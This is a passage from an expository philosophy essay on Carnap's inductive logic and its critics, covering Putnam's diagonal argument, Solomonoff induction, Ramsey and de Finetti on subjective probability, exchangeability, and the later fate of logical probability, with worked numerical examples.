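| 5 | 3 | not P | 3/7 |
| 99 | 50 | not P | 50/101 |
| 100 | 50 | P | 1/2 |

When P and non-P alternate, starting with P, exactly n of the first 2n events are P, so the probability that the next event is P is (n + 1)/(2n + 2), which is always 1/2. After 2n + 1 events, there has been one more P than non-P, so the probability that the next event is non-P is (n + 1)/(2n + 3), which is always below 1/2. The correct event therefore never has a probability above 1/2. Hintikka's predictions with λ = 2 are the same from the third event on, because by then both a P and a non-P have occurred.

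Someone who started with $1 and used m* in the betting game described earlier would have about 12 cents after 100 alternating events. That is the worst possible result, although few sequences are easier to predict.

Groves shows why order matters with a game from the philosopher Jon Williamson. A score starts at zero, and each toss of a fair coin raises or lowers it by one. The result is blue if the new score is zero or more, and red otherwise. If the first three results are red, blue and blue, the score must be 1, so the next result is certain to be blue. If they are blue, blue and red, the score must be −1, so the next result is blue with probability 1/2. Both samples contain two blues and one red, so m* gives blue a probability of 3/5 in both cases.

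We can repair m* for the alternating sequence by counting how often each kind of event follows the other. The last of 100 alternating events is not P, and each of the 49 earlier non-Ps was followed by a P. If we apply the prediction rule only to the events that came after a non-P, the probability that the next event is P is (49 + 1)/(49 + 2), or about 0.98. Skyrms later developed a version of Carnap's inductive logic for sequences in which each event depends on the one before it.

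Groves defends symmetry as one useful assumption among others, since statisticians often begin by assuming that the order of their observations carries no information. This defence is fair if people can tell in advance when order matters. But someone who starts from a symmetrical measure can't find out from the evidence that they should have started from another one, so they have to notice the pattern in some way that the measure does not describe.

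### Putnam's diagonal argument

A measure can learn one pattern by counting which outcomes follow which, but Putnam's essay for the Schilpp volume was meant to show that no measure can learn every pattern. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam took the aim of inductive logic to be the design of a universal "learning machine" that could extrapolate any regularity a good scientist could find.

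Putnam considered an infinite sequence of individuals in a fixed order, each of which either has a property G or lacks it. A sequence is *computable* if some computer program, given unlimited time and memory, could work out whether any particular individual is G. The alternating sequence is computable, and so is the sequence in which exactly the individuals at prime-numbered positions are G. In a slightly simplified form, his two conditions on a measure are:

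1. If the actual sequence is computable, then after enough individuals the measure gives the correct next item a probability above 1/2, and this probability stays above 1/2 from then on.
2. A computer program can work out the probabilities that the measure gives.

The first condition is modest, since it doesn't require near-certainty or set a deadline. Putnam defended it by arguing that existing scientific methods can eventually find any such pattern, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must find it too. He included the second condition because a measure that nobody can compute would be "of no use to anybody".

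No measure satisfies both. Take any measure that satisfies the second condition, and build a sequence as follows:

- Compute the probability that the first individual is G. If it is above 1/2, make the individual not G. Otherwise, make it G.
- Compute the probability that the second individual is G, given the first. Again, make it not G if the probability is above 1/2, and G otherwise.
- Continue in the same way, each time using the whole sequence so far as evidence.

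The sequence is computable, because these instructions amount to a program for producing it. At every step, we choose an item whose probability is at most 1/2 on the evidence so far, so the measure never gives the correct next item a probability above 1/2, and the first condition fails. Logicians call this a *diagonal* argument, after a method Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain all the real numbers.

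The construction produces the alternating sequence when we apply it to m*. The first individual has probability 1/2 of being G, so we make it G. The second then has probability 2/3, so we make it not G. The third has probability 1/2 again, and so on. If we instead use the measure that counts what follows G and what follows not G, the sequence begins G, G, not G, and then repeats G, G, not G, not G forever. We could repair the measure again by counting what follows each pair of individuals, but the construction would then produce another sequence.

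Putnam's own second condition was weaker. At any point in the sequence, it must be possible to compute how many Gs in a row would bring the probability of another G above 1/2. Under m*, for example, eleven Gs are enough after ten non-Gs. To defeat a measure that satisfies this condition, we add Gs until the probability of another G is above 1/2, add one non-G, and repeat. The measure is then wrong again and again, though it may be right in between.

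The proof shows that every computable measure fails to learn some computable sequence, not that there is a computable sequence that no computable measure can learn. We can always build a measure that learns a particular sequence by giving that sequence some weight in advance. Suppose we give half the weight to the alternating sequence and divide the other half as m* does. After four alternating items, the probability that the whole sequence alternates is 30/31. But this measure is also computable, so it fails to learn some other computable sequence. Hintikka did much the same for laws when he gave "everything is P" a positive weight of its own.

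### Carnap's reply

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among individuals, so Putnam's difficulties did not apply to them. Sterkenburg points out that Carnap planned to extend inductive logic to ordered individuals, and for that project he should have agreed that a system is too weak if it can't learn from an individual's position. So Carnap and Putnam disagreed about which patterns a measure ought to find.

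Carnap wanted to consider only "laws of finite span". Under such a law, each event depends only on a fixed number of immediately preceding events, not on its absolute position in the sequence. The alternating sequence and the sequence that alternates two Gs with two non-Gs both follow such laws, but the sequence of primes does not. Carnap wrote that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law".

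This restriction does avoid the proof. With two possible outcomes, a deterministic law of finite span is a finite table giving the next event for each possible recent history, so a computer can list all such laws. A computable measure can give each of them some weight and learn whichever one is true. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that this measure cannot learn, but that sequence follows no law of finite span.

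It is harder to say whether the restriction is reasonable. Physicists do avoid laws that mention absolute positions, but people can learn some of the patterns it excludes. Someone who received a signal with pulses at exactly the prime-numbered seconds would probably notice the pattern after a few minutes and expect the next pulse at the right time. If inductive logic is to reconstruct how people learn, it seems odd to exclude such patterns.

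Groves sets out three further replies by Carnap. The first is that scientists also care about simplicity, so they may reasonably prefer a simple false hypothesis to a complicated true one that fits the evidence equally well. Groves finds this reply plausible but hard to judge. But a preference for simplicity does not seem to be an obstacle to the first condition. Suppose we rank hypotheses by simplicity and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the fourth is true, each of the three simpler ones will sooner or later make a wrong prediction and drop out, and the fourth will eventually prevail over the more complicated ones.

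The second reply is that long-run behaviour has little to do with practical usefulness. A method might work well for a hundred trillion observations and fail only after that, as Groves illustrates. This is a good point about the first condition in general, but m* gives wrong or useless predictions on the alternating sequence from the start.

In his third reply, Carnap objected to rules that tell people when to accept a hypothesis. Suppose someone has drawn 60 black and 40 white balls from an urn, and can win $100 by betting correctly on the next colour. Neither prediction is safe enough to accept, but betting on black is clearly rational. Groves thinks this objection to Putnam's use of a threshold is reasonable. But we can state the difficulty without mentioning acceptance. In the betting game, someone who uses a computable measure never makes a profit on the sequence that Putnam's construction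 produces for it, while someone who knew the program that generates the sequence could double their money every time.

### Whether any other method does better

Putnam thought the problem was using measures at all, and he proposed the *hypothetico-deductive method* instead. In this method, people propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage they rely on the earliest one that still fits the data. If one of them proposes the true hypothesis, they will all eventually adopt it and keep it. Putnam took this to show that prediction requires theories, and that Carnap was wrong to try to predict future observations from past ones without them.

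Carnap said that he entirely agreed about theories. Sterkenburg quotes him explaining that he had so far studied only simple languages for describing observations, and that theoretical science would need a new inductive logic. That may be so, but if the new logic still gave computable probabilities for the next observation, we could construct a sequence to defeat it in the same way. Carnap had better grounds to question the second condition. In 1950 he had said that c is not computable in general, because inductive logic contains deductive logic, and no program can decide every question of deductive logic in a rich enough language. But he expected c to be computable in restricted cases, and the predictions in Putnam's argument are about as simple as predictions can be.

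The comparison with Putnam's own method is unfair, as Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour argued in 1994. Putnam's method finds the true hypothesis only if someone proposes it, and he did not say where proposals come from. No computer program could supply them all. If a program could list every computable sequence and nothing else, we could build a new sequence that differs from the first on the list at the first place, from the second at the second place, and so on. This sequence would be computable but missing from the list. So if the source of hypotheses is part of Putnam's method, the method also fails one of his conditions. If hypotheses can come from outside the method, a follower of Carnap could use the same source and give each new hypothesis some weight.

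Sterkenburg agrees, and states the parallel between Putnam's method and the measures exactly. For every computable sequence, some computable version of Putnam's method would learn it, and so would some computable measure, but no single computable version of either can learn them all. He also notes that any measure can be written as a weighted average of hypotheses about the sequence, so a follower of Carnap can still use theories. On his account, Putnam was right that there can be no universal learning machine, but wrong to think that measures have a defect that other methods lack.

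The best-known attempt to build one came from the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 set out to find the degree of confirmation, in Carnap's sense, of the next symbol in a long sequence. In a simple version of his idea, the prior is a weighted average of all computable measures, each with a positive weight. Suppose that the true sequence is computable and that the measure that gives it probability 1 has a weight of 1/1024. However long the sequence runs, the prior gives the symbols so far a probability of at least 1/1024. That probability at least halves each time the prior gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen no more than ten times. The prior therefore meets Putnam's first condition for every computable pattern, and so it can't meet the second.

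Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines whether a weaker second condition would help. In Leonid Levin's version of Solomonoff's proposal, a computer can approximate the prior weight of any finite sequence ever more closely from below, although nobody can tell how close it has come. But a prediction is a ratio of two such weights, and Sterkenburg shows by another diagonal construction that no computer can approximate the predictions even in this way. Anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop calculating at some point. If they decide when to stop by a computable rule, their predictions are computable, and there is a computable sequence that they will never learn.

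## How subjective probability took over

While Carnap was looking for a measure that logic could justify, a rival theory that did not need one was gaining support. Subjective Bayesians require only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. Two people with the same evidence may therefore disagree without either being unreasonable. A subjective Bayesian can adopt m* and reproduce all its predictions, but regards it as one opinion among many.

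### Ramsey's objection

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out the first version of subjective probability in 1926, almost twenty years before Carnap published m*. He began by objecting to the logical relations that Keynes had described: "There really do not seem to be any such things" (quoted in Patrick Suppes's *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*). Keynes supposed that people can perceive these relations, at least in some cases. Ramsey could not, and people agreed so little about them that he suspected nobody else could either.

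Ramsey suggested trying the simplest possible pair of sentences, "this is red" and "that is red". If probability were a logical relation, it should be easiest to see here, yet nobody claims to know what probability one sentence gives the other. Carnap's measures give different answers. The probability is 1/2 under m†, 2/3 under m* if "red" is the only predicate, and 3/5 under m* if there is a second one. Carnap did not need to perceive the relation, because he defined it, but he then had to justify his definition. By 1963 he was appealing to intuitive judgements about induction, which Ramsey could have questioned in the same way.

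Ramsey measured a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure that it will not. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability never expose anyone to a certain loss of this kind. Ramsey therefore saw these rules as a logic of consistency. He placed induction in what he called human logic, the study of mental habits that help people reach the truth.

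Keynes conceded a good deal of this after Ramsey died in 1930. He agreed that Ramsey had shown the calculus of probabilities to be a set of rules for consistent belief, in a passage reproduced in *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014). Historians still disagree about what else he took from Ramsey. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, argues that the standard account is too narrowly focused on the consequences for probability theory.

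### De Finetti's theorem

Consistency alone is not enough for learning from experience, since m† obeys all the rules of probability but does not allow such learning. Bruno de Finetti showed that a person needs to add very little to consistency in order to learn. His theorem concerns exchangeable probabilities, which Carnap called symmetrical and which do not depend on the order of the individuals.

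Zabell starts with a finite version. Any exchangeable probabilities for N individuals match those for picking one of N + 1 urns at random and then drawing all N of its balls without replacement. The first urn contains no black balls, the second contains one, and so on up to N. People whose exchangeable probabilities differ disagree only about how likely each urn is. Under m*, every urn is equally likely. Prior B, from the two-ball example, gives probability 0.8 to the urn with one black ball and 0.1 to each of the others. Drawing a black ball then makes a second one less likely, because the first was probably the only one in the urn.

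The better-known version, which de Finetti proved in 1931, covers sequences that can go on forever. Here the long-run frequency of P, written θ (theta), takes the place of the contents of the urn. If someone's probabilities are exchangeable however many individuals they consider, there is exactly one probability distribution F over the values of θ from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular sequence with a Ps and b non-Ps,

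probability of the sequence = ∫₀¹ θ^a (1 − θ)^b dF(θ)

If θ were known and the individuals were independent, the sequence would have probability θ^a (1 − θ)^b. The integral averages this over the possible values of θ, giving more weight to values the person thinks more likely. For example, suppose someone thinks θ is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. The sequence "P, P, not P" then has probability (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4)/2, or 0.12.

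Anyone whose probabilities are exchangeable in this sense therefore behaves as if they were uncertain about a frequency, but they need not believe that the coin or the urn has an unknown probability of its own. De Finetti (1951) wrote in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* that the trials in such a case are exchangeable but not independent, and that they have no constant probability. On his view, "independent" also describes an opinion, since it means that the person would not change their probability for one trial after learning the result of another.

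### m* as a flat prior

To get m* for one predicate, we only need to spread F evenly, so that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The integral is then

∫₀¹ θ^a (1 − θ)^b dθ = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

We can show this without calculus, using an argument that goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Bayes. We throw N + 1 points at random onto a line of length 1. θ is the distance of the first point from the left end, and each later point counts as P if it lands to the left of the first. Once θ is fixed, each later point has probability θ of being P, independently of the others, so the integral gives the probability of any particular sequence.

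But the first point is equally likely to be in any position from the left among the N + 1. The number of Ps is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to N, and each number has probability 1/(N + 1). Exactly a Ps can occur in N!/(a! b!) orders, where b = N − a. These orders are equally probable, so each has probability a! b!/(N + 1)!, which is the value of the integral.

This is also Carnap's formula for the m* weight of a state description when there are two Q-properties. The sequence "black, white, black, black" gets 3! × 1!/5! = 1/20, the figure he gave in 1955. Carnap's equal weights on structures result from spreading probability evenly over every possible long-run frequency. With more than two Q-properties, m* corresponds to spreading it evenly over every possible set of long-run proportions.

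W. E. Johnson had come close to this in 1924. Besides his permutation postulate, he assumed a "combination postulate", which says that every set of counts for the different kinds is equally likely before any observation. Zabell reports that Johnson derived from the two postulates that, with k kinds in all, the next individual is of a given kind with probability (n + 1)/(s + k), where n of the s individuals observed so far are of that kind. This is the prediction rule of m*, and it was in print 21 years before Carnap's first paper on it.

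Other measures correspond to other opinions about θ.

| Opinion about the long-run frequency of P | Corresponding measure | Next is P, after 1 P in 1 | Next is P, after 10 Ps in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly 1/2 | m† | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| density 6θ(1 − θ), highest at 1/2 | λ = 4 | 3/5 | 6/7 |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | m* | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| 1/3 on exactly 0, 1/3 on exactly 1, 1/3 spread evenly | Hintikka's, with equal thirds | 8/9 | 143/144 |

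Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had proposed putting some weight on exactly 0 and exactly 1 as early as 1919, so that evidence could make a universal law probable. Zabell thinks this removes the old objection that laws always get probability zero. He points out that someone whose prior gives a law no weight is certain that the law is false, and so is not neutral about it.

### Learning without a privileged prior

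The formula also shows where learning comes from. Let μ be the average value of θ according to someone's opinion, and V its variance. The probability that a is P is μ, and the probability that a and c are both P is the average of θ², which equals μ² + V. The probability that c is P, given that a is, is therefore

(μ² + V)/μ = μ + V/μ

Finding one P raises the probability of another whenever V is above zero, that is, whenever the person is not already certain of the frequency. Under m*, μ is 1/2 and V is 1/12, so the probability rises to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Under m†, V is zero, so the probability doesn't change. Carnap had to choose his weights so that people could learn from experience, but anyone who thinks that order doesn't matter and is unsure of the frequency will learn from it anyway, without having to claim that one prior is right.

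De Finetti therefore saw no reason to single out the even spread. At a conference in the summer of 1950, he described Carnap's theory as adopting equal prior probabilities for purely formal reasons. He knew the theory only through two papers by Gerhard Tintner and S. F. James. He allowed that these reasons might lead someone to hold that opinion, but said that adopting it was still "the choice of an opinion" and did not follow from having none. Someone who does not know the temperature, he said, does not therefore believe that it is zero degrees, and would in any case have to say whether they meant Celsius or Fahrenheit.

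De Finetti also answered the worry that this leaves everyone with their own conclusions. Under mild conditions, people with different priors come closer together as they share more evidence. Suppose one person spreads θ evenly from 0 to 1, and another expects P to be rare and starts as if they had already seen one P in ten individuals. After 700 Ps in 1,000 individuals, the first gives the next individual a probability of about 0.700 of being P, and the second about 0.694. The conditions exclude, for example, someone who is certain that θ is below 1/2, because they will never give the next individual a probability above 1/2 of being P, whatever they see.

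Zabell calls this a solution to Hume's problem, and a rare case of a deep philosophical problem that "has yielded to direct attack". He argues that people who judge past and future exchangeable must expect future frequencies to resemble past ones, or be inconsistent. Calling this a solution seems too generous, because Hume had no reason to grant that past and future are exchangeable. A person who expects the sun to stop rising next Tuesday has probabilities that are not exchangeable but may still be consistent.

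Richard Jeffrey tried to do without exchangeability in *Probabilism and Induction*, which he wrote in the 1980s. Suppose someone counts 21 aces in the first hundred throws of a die, without keeping track of which throws they were, and still thinks the next throw is as likely to be an ace as each of the first hundred. The probabilities for the first hundred must add up to 21, so each is 0.21, and so is the probability for the next throw. Someone using m*, with "ace" as the only predicate, would not judge all 101 throws alike, because they would give each of the earlier throws 0.21 but the next one 22/102, or about 0.216.

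Jeffrey foresaw the objection that this begs the question, because the person brings the judgement of equality to the evidence. He replied that people learn to make such judgements, just as they learn to read a scale. Someone who wants to guess a stranger's weight might weigh another person of similar build. The reading helps only if the guesser can judge builds, and no general rule can replace that skill.

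Jeffrey also rejected the fear that without further rules people could believe whatever they liked, which he compared to the idea that everything is permitted if God is dead. No law of logic stops someone from deciding for no reason that a stranger weighs 132 pounds, but Jeffrey doubted that they could actually believe it. His doubt is plausible in this example but less reassuring where people do hold strong opinions on little evidence, because a subjectivist can criticise them only if their opinions are inconsistent.

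### Credence and credibility

According to Sznajder, this kind of subjectivism entered the debates among Carnap and his colleagues only in the 1950s, after the American statistician Leonard Savage popularized it. John Kemeny, who was working closely with Carnap at the time, introduced him to it. Carnap then began to describe probability1 as the value that a rational person should use to calculate an action's expected utility. Sznajder reports that Carnap eventually stopped presenting his subject as a theory of confirmation.

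One reason for dropping the word "confirmation" appears in Carnap's preface to the 1962 second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He admitted there that the word can mean either how probable h is given e, which he called firmness, or how much e raises the probability of h, which he called increase in firmness. His theory had always been about firmness. After a hundred Ps in a row, m* gives another P a probability of 101/102, and one more P raises this only to 102/103. The prediction is very firm, but the last observation added hardly anything to its firmness.

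He also came to distinguish *credence* from *credibility*. A person's credence is their actual degree of belief at a particular time. Their credibility function describes the lasting disposition behind it: how strongly they would believe h if e were all they knew. In 1963 Carnap called his logical measures "rational credibility functions". When he limited symmetry to the initial measure in 1971, he explained that it applies to credibility but not to credence. He added that de Finetti, Savage and Jeffrey were quite right to restrict symmetry to special cases, since they used "probability" to mean credence.

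For example, suppose there are three individuals, a, b and c, and someone starts from m*, which is symmetrical. If they learn that at least one of a and b is P, they should give "a is P" a probability of 3/4 and "c is P" a probability of 5/8. Swapping the names a and c now makes a difference, but this is not an error, because the person's credibility function treats all three individuals alike and their credence reflects what they have learned about a and b.

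The distinction may help with a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised for subjective Bayesians in 1980. Scientists often count a fact in favour of a theory even though they knew the fact before anyone proposed the theory. If they are already certain of the fact, conditioning on it changes none of their degrees of belief, so it seems unable to support anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* reports a reply by Peter Brössel, who measures the support with the initial probabilities. Someone who has long known that a is P can still say that this supports "c is P", because m* gives "c is P" an initial probability of 1/2 and a probability of 2/3 given "a is P".

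However, the distinction doesn't show that credibility must be symmetrical. A subjectivist can accept that people have lasting dispositions to respond to evidence and ask why it is irrational for a disposition to treat c and d differently from the start. Carnap still gave his 1950 argument that someone who knows nothing about either has no reason to treat them differently.

### Whether Carnap became a subjectivist

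Many of the people who know this work best think Carnap moved towards subjectivism. Sznajder (2018), in *What Is Probability, Or*, names Brian Skyrms, Zabell, Maria Carla Galavotti and John Earman among them. Carnap had gone from one measure to ever larger families of them, and Jeffrey saw no reason to think Carnap would have stopped there had he lived. Jeffrey took what looked like the next step and accepted every measure that obeys the rules of probability.

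Zabell developed this reading most recently in *Carnap on Probability and Induction* (2024), a chapter of the collection *Interpreting Carnap*. He says that Carnap's views changed substantially in the two decades after 1950, and that the extent of the change often goes unappreciated. In his last papers, Carnap assigned probabilities to events or propositions, as mathematicians do, and no longer to sentences of a formal language. Zabell thinks this marks a deeper change, from a "Carnap1" to a "Carnap2". *Inductive Logic*, which Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus updated in 2026, calls this "probably an exaggeration".

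Carnap denied that he had changed sides, insisting in 1963 that nothing he had ever said made his concept of probability "subjectivistic". Sznajder accepts this and argues that his theory changed less than his informal description of the concept he wanted to make precise, which shifted from support by evidence to rational decision. On her reading, he was building a framework of possibilities for others to use and never set out to discover objective logical relations, so offering more possibilities did not mean abandoning his original aim. She finds no definition of the two terms on which the early Carnap is clearly a logicist and the late Carnap clearly a subjectivist.

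Part of the disagreement is about what "subjectivist" means. Carnap was a subjectivist by 1952 in the sense of thinking that people with the same evidence can reasonably have different degrees of belief, since he let them choose their own λ. He was never one in the sense of requiring only consistency, because he also required symmetry to the end. Zabell described the difference in much this way in his 2008 chapter *Carnap on probability and induction*, which has the same title as his 2024 chapter. He said Carnap started from the same broad class of measures as Ramsey and de Finetti but tried to narrow it.

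The drift reading seems right about what Carnap was willing to allow, but Sznajder also seems right that he could allow it without giving up his aims. Her view is hardest to reconcile with the 1950 passages in which Carnap planned to narrow the class of functions until he could select one.

### The decline

Carnap's programme had few followers by his death in 1970. No one seems to have polled philosophers about this, but several people in the field left statements that show how opinion changed.

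De Finetti, the harshest critic, wrote in his 1974 preface to *Theory of Probability*, which *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reprints, that attempts to give the subject firmer philosophical or logical foundations had "only served to generate confusion and obscurity". In the 1980s Jeffrey called it "hopeless" to pick out some probability functions as the logical ones, and doubted that anyone had been interested enough to continue the project after Carnap's death. He knew that Domenico Costantini saw himself as continuing it, but thought Costantini's programme very different. In 1989 Zabell wrote that logical probability would have been possible if Wittgenstein's early philosophy had succeeded in finding a language that matched reality piece by piece. Its failure, he thought, doomed every attempt to construct one.

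These writers were all subjectivists and had some interest in declaring a rival theory finished, but Carnap's defenders describe the situation in much the same way. In *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, first published in 2006, Maher complained about the common objections that logical probabilities do not exist or are arbitrary. In 2015 Groves wrote that philosophers still largely shared the consensus that Goodman, Toulmin, Putnam, Salmon and Lakatos had formed between 1946 and 1968. He found this striking because scholars had by then reopened almost every other part of Carnap's philosophy, including his views on logic, mathematics and scientific theories.

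Sznajder says that some of the early hostility came from critics who mistakenly thought Carnap endorsed a single rational confirmation function, which they found far too strict. By the time he made clear that he allowed many, subjectivism offered the same flexibility without the formal languages. Zabell suggested in 2008 that Carnap's logical notation attracted a generation of philosophers but limited his influence in statistics, mathematics and the sciences.

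Statisticians turned to subjective probability for their own reasons. *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)* quotes the British statistician Dennis Lindley, who recalled in 2000 that he had set out half a century earlier to put the methods of his day on a logical, mathematical basis. He thought Savage had done this, starting from the choices of a consistent person.

### What survives

Parts of Carnap's programme are still active. Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and others at Manchester treat inductive logic as pure mathematics. They ask which measures satisfy a given principle and which principles imply or exclude one another, and leave it to others to apply the results. Groves regards a 2015 book by Paris and Vencovská as the culmination of this work. The group has also extended many of Carnap's results to predicates for relations, which he mostly left aside.

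Their theorems give little hope of finding a single right measure, since attractive principles often conflict. One principle requires that learning that one villager is a woman should never make it less probable that another is a young woman, whatever else is known. The same applies to any other property and a narrower one that falls under it. Together with symmetry, regularity and equal treatment of the Q-properties, this principle leads to a different family of measures from Carnap's. In one of its measures for the census, one kind of villager makes up 70 per cent of the population in the long run and each of the other three makes up 10 per cent. Each of the four kinds is equally likely to be the common one. Someone who starts from this measure and meets a young woman raises the probability that the next villager is also a young woman from 0.25 to 0.52. Even if everyone they meet after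 that is a young woman, the probability will never rise above 0.7.

Objective Bayesians still hold that evidence limits reasonable belief much more tightly than consistency does. The British philosopher Jon Williamson defends a version in which degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, fit whatever is known about physical chances, and otherwise be as noncommittal as possible. For someone with no evidence, the most noncommittal assignment is m†, which gives every state description the same probability. Williamson can accept this because on his view people do not learn only by conditioning a prior. If most ravens in a large sample are black, people learn something about the chance that a raven is black, and they must adjust their degrees of belief directly to fit it. This moves the inductive step into the statistical methods used to infer the chance from the sample.

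Timothy Williamson, another British philosopher, keeps the idea of an initial probability but does not try to construct one. His measure represents something like "the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation", and the evidence then determines how probable each hypothesis is. He says he differs from Carnap in not assuming that the measure can be defined in terms of the form of sentences. *Inductive Logic* calls this slightly misleading, because Carnap defined m* that way only in an appendix and otherwise stated general conditions on measures. Williamson says little about what his initial probabilities are, so his theory avoids the objections to m* partly because it gives no numbers. Carnap's question is still respectable, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on interpretations of probability, as revised in 2023, still lists objective support by evidence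 as one of three main concepts, alongside degrees of confidence and physical probability.

Carnap's formulas are most common today in statistics, where people derive them from de Finetti's theorem and Bayes, usually without mentioning Carnap. Statisticians call the distribution over long-run proportions that yields his λ rule a *Dirichlet distribution*. They call m*'s prediction rule add-one smoothing, because it adds one imaginary case of each kind to the data, and they are willing to add amounts other than one.

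Statisticians often have to use a different λ from the one that m* implies. Suppose someone wants to predict the next word of a text from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and the first 1,000 words include 400 different ones. The rule for m* gives each of the 49,600 unused words a probability of 1/51,000, so the next word has a 97 per cent chance of being one that has not appeared yet, which is absurd for ordinary prose. If we add a hundredth of a case for each word instead of a whole one, λ falls from 50,000 to 500 and the chance of a new word falls to 33 per cent. A statistician would choose between such values by trying them on other texts.
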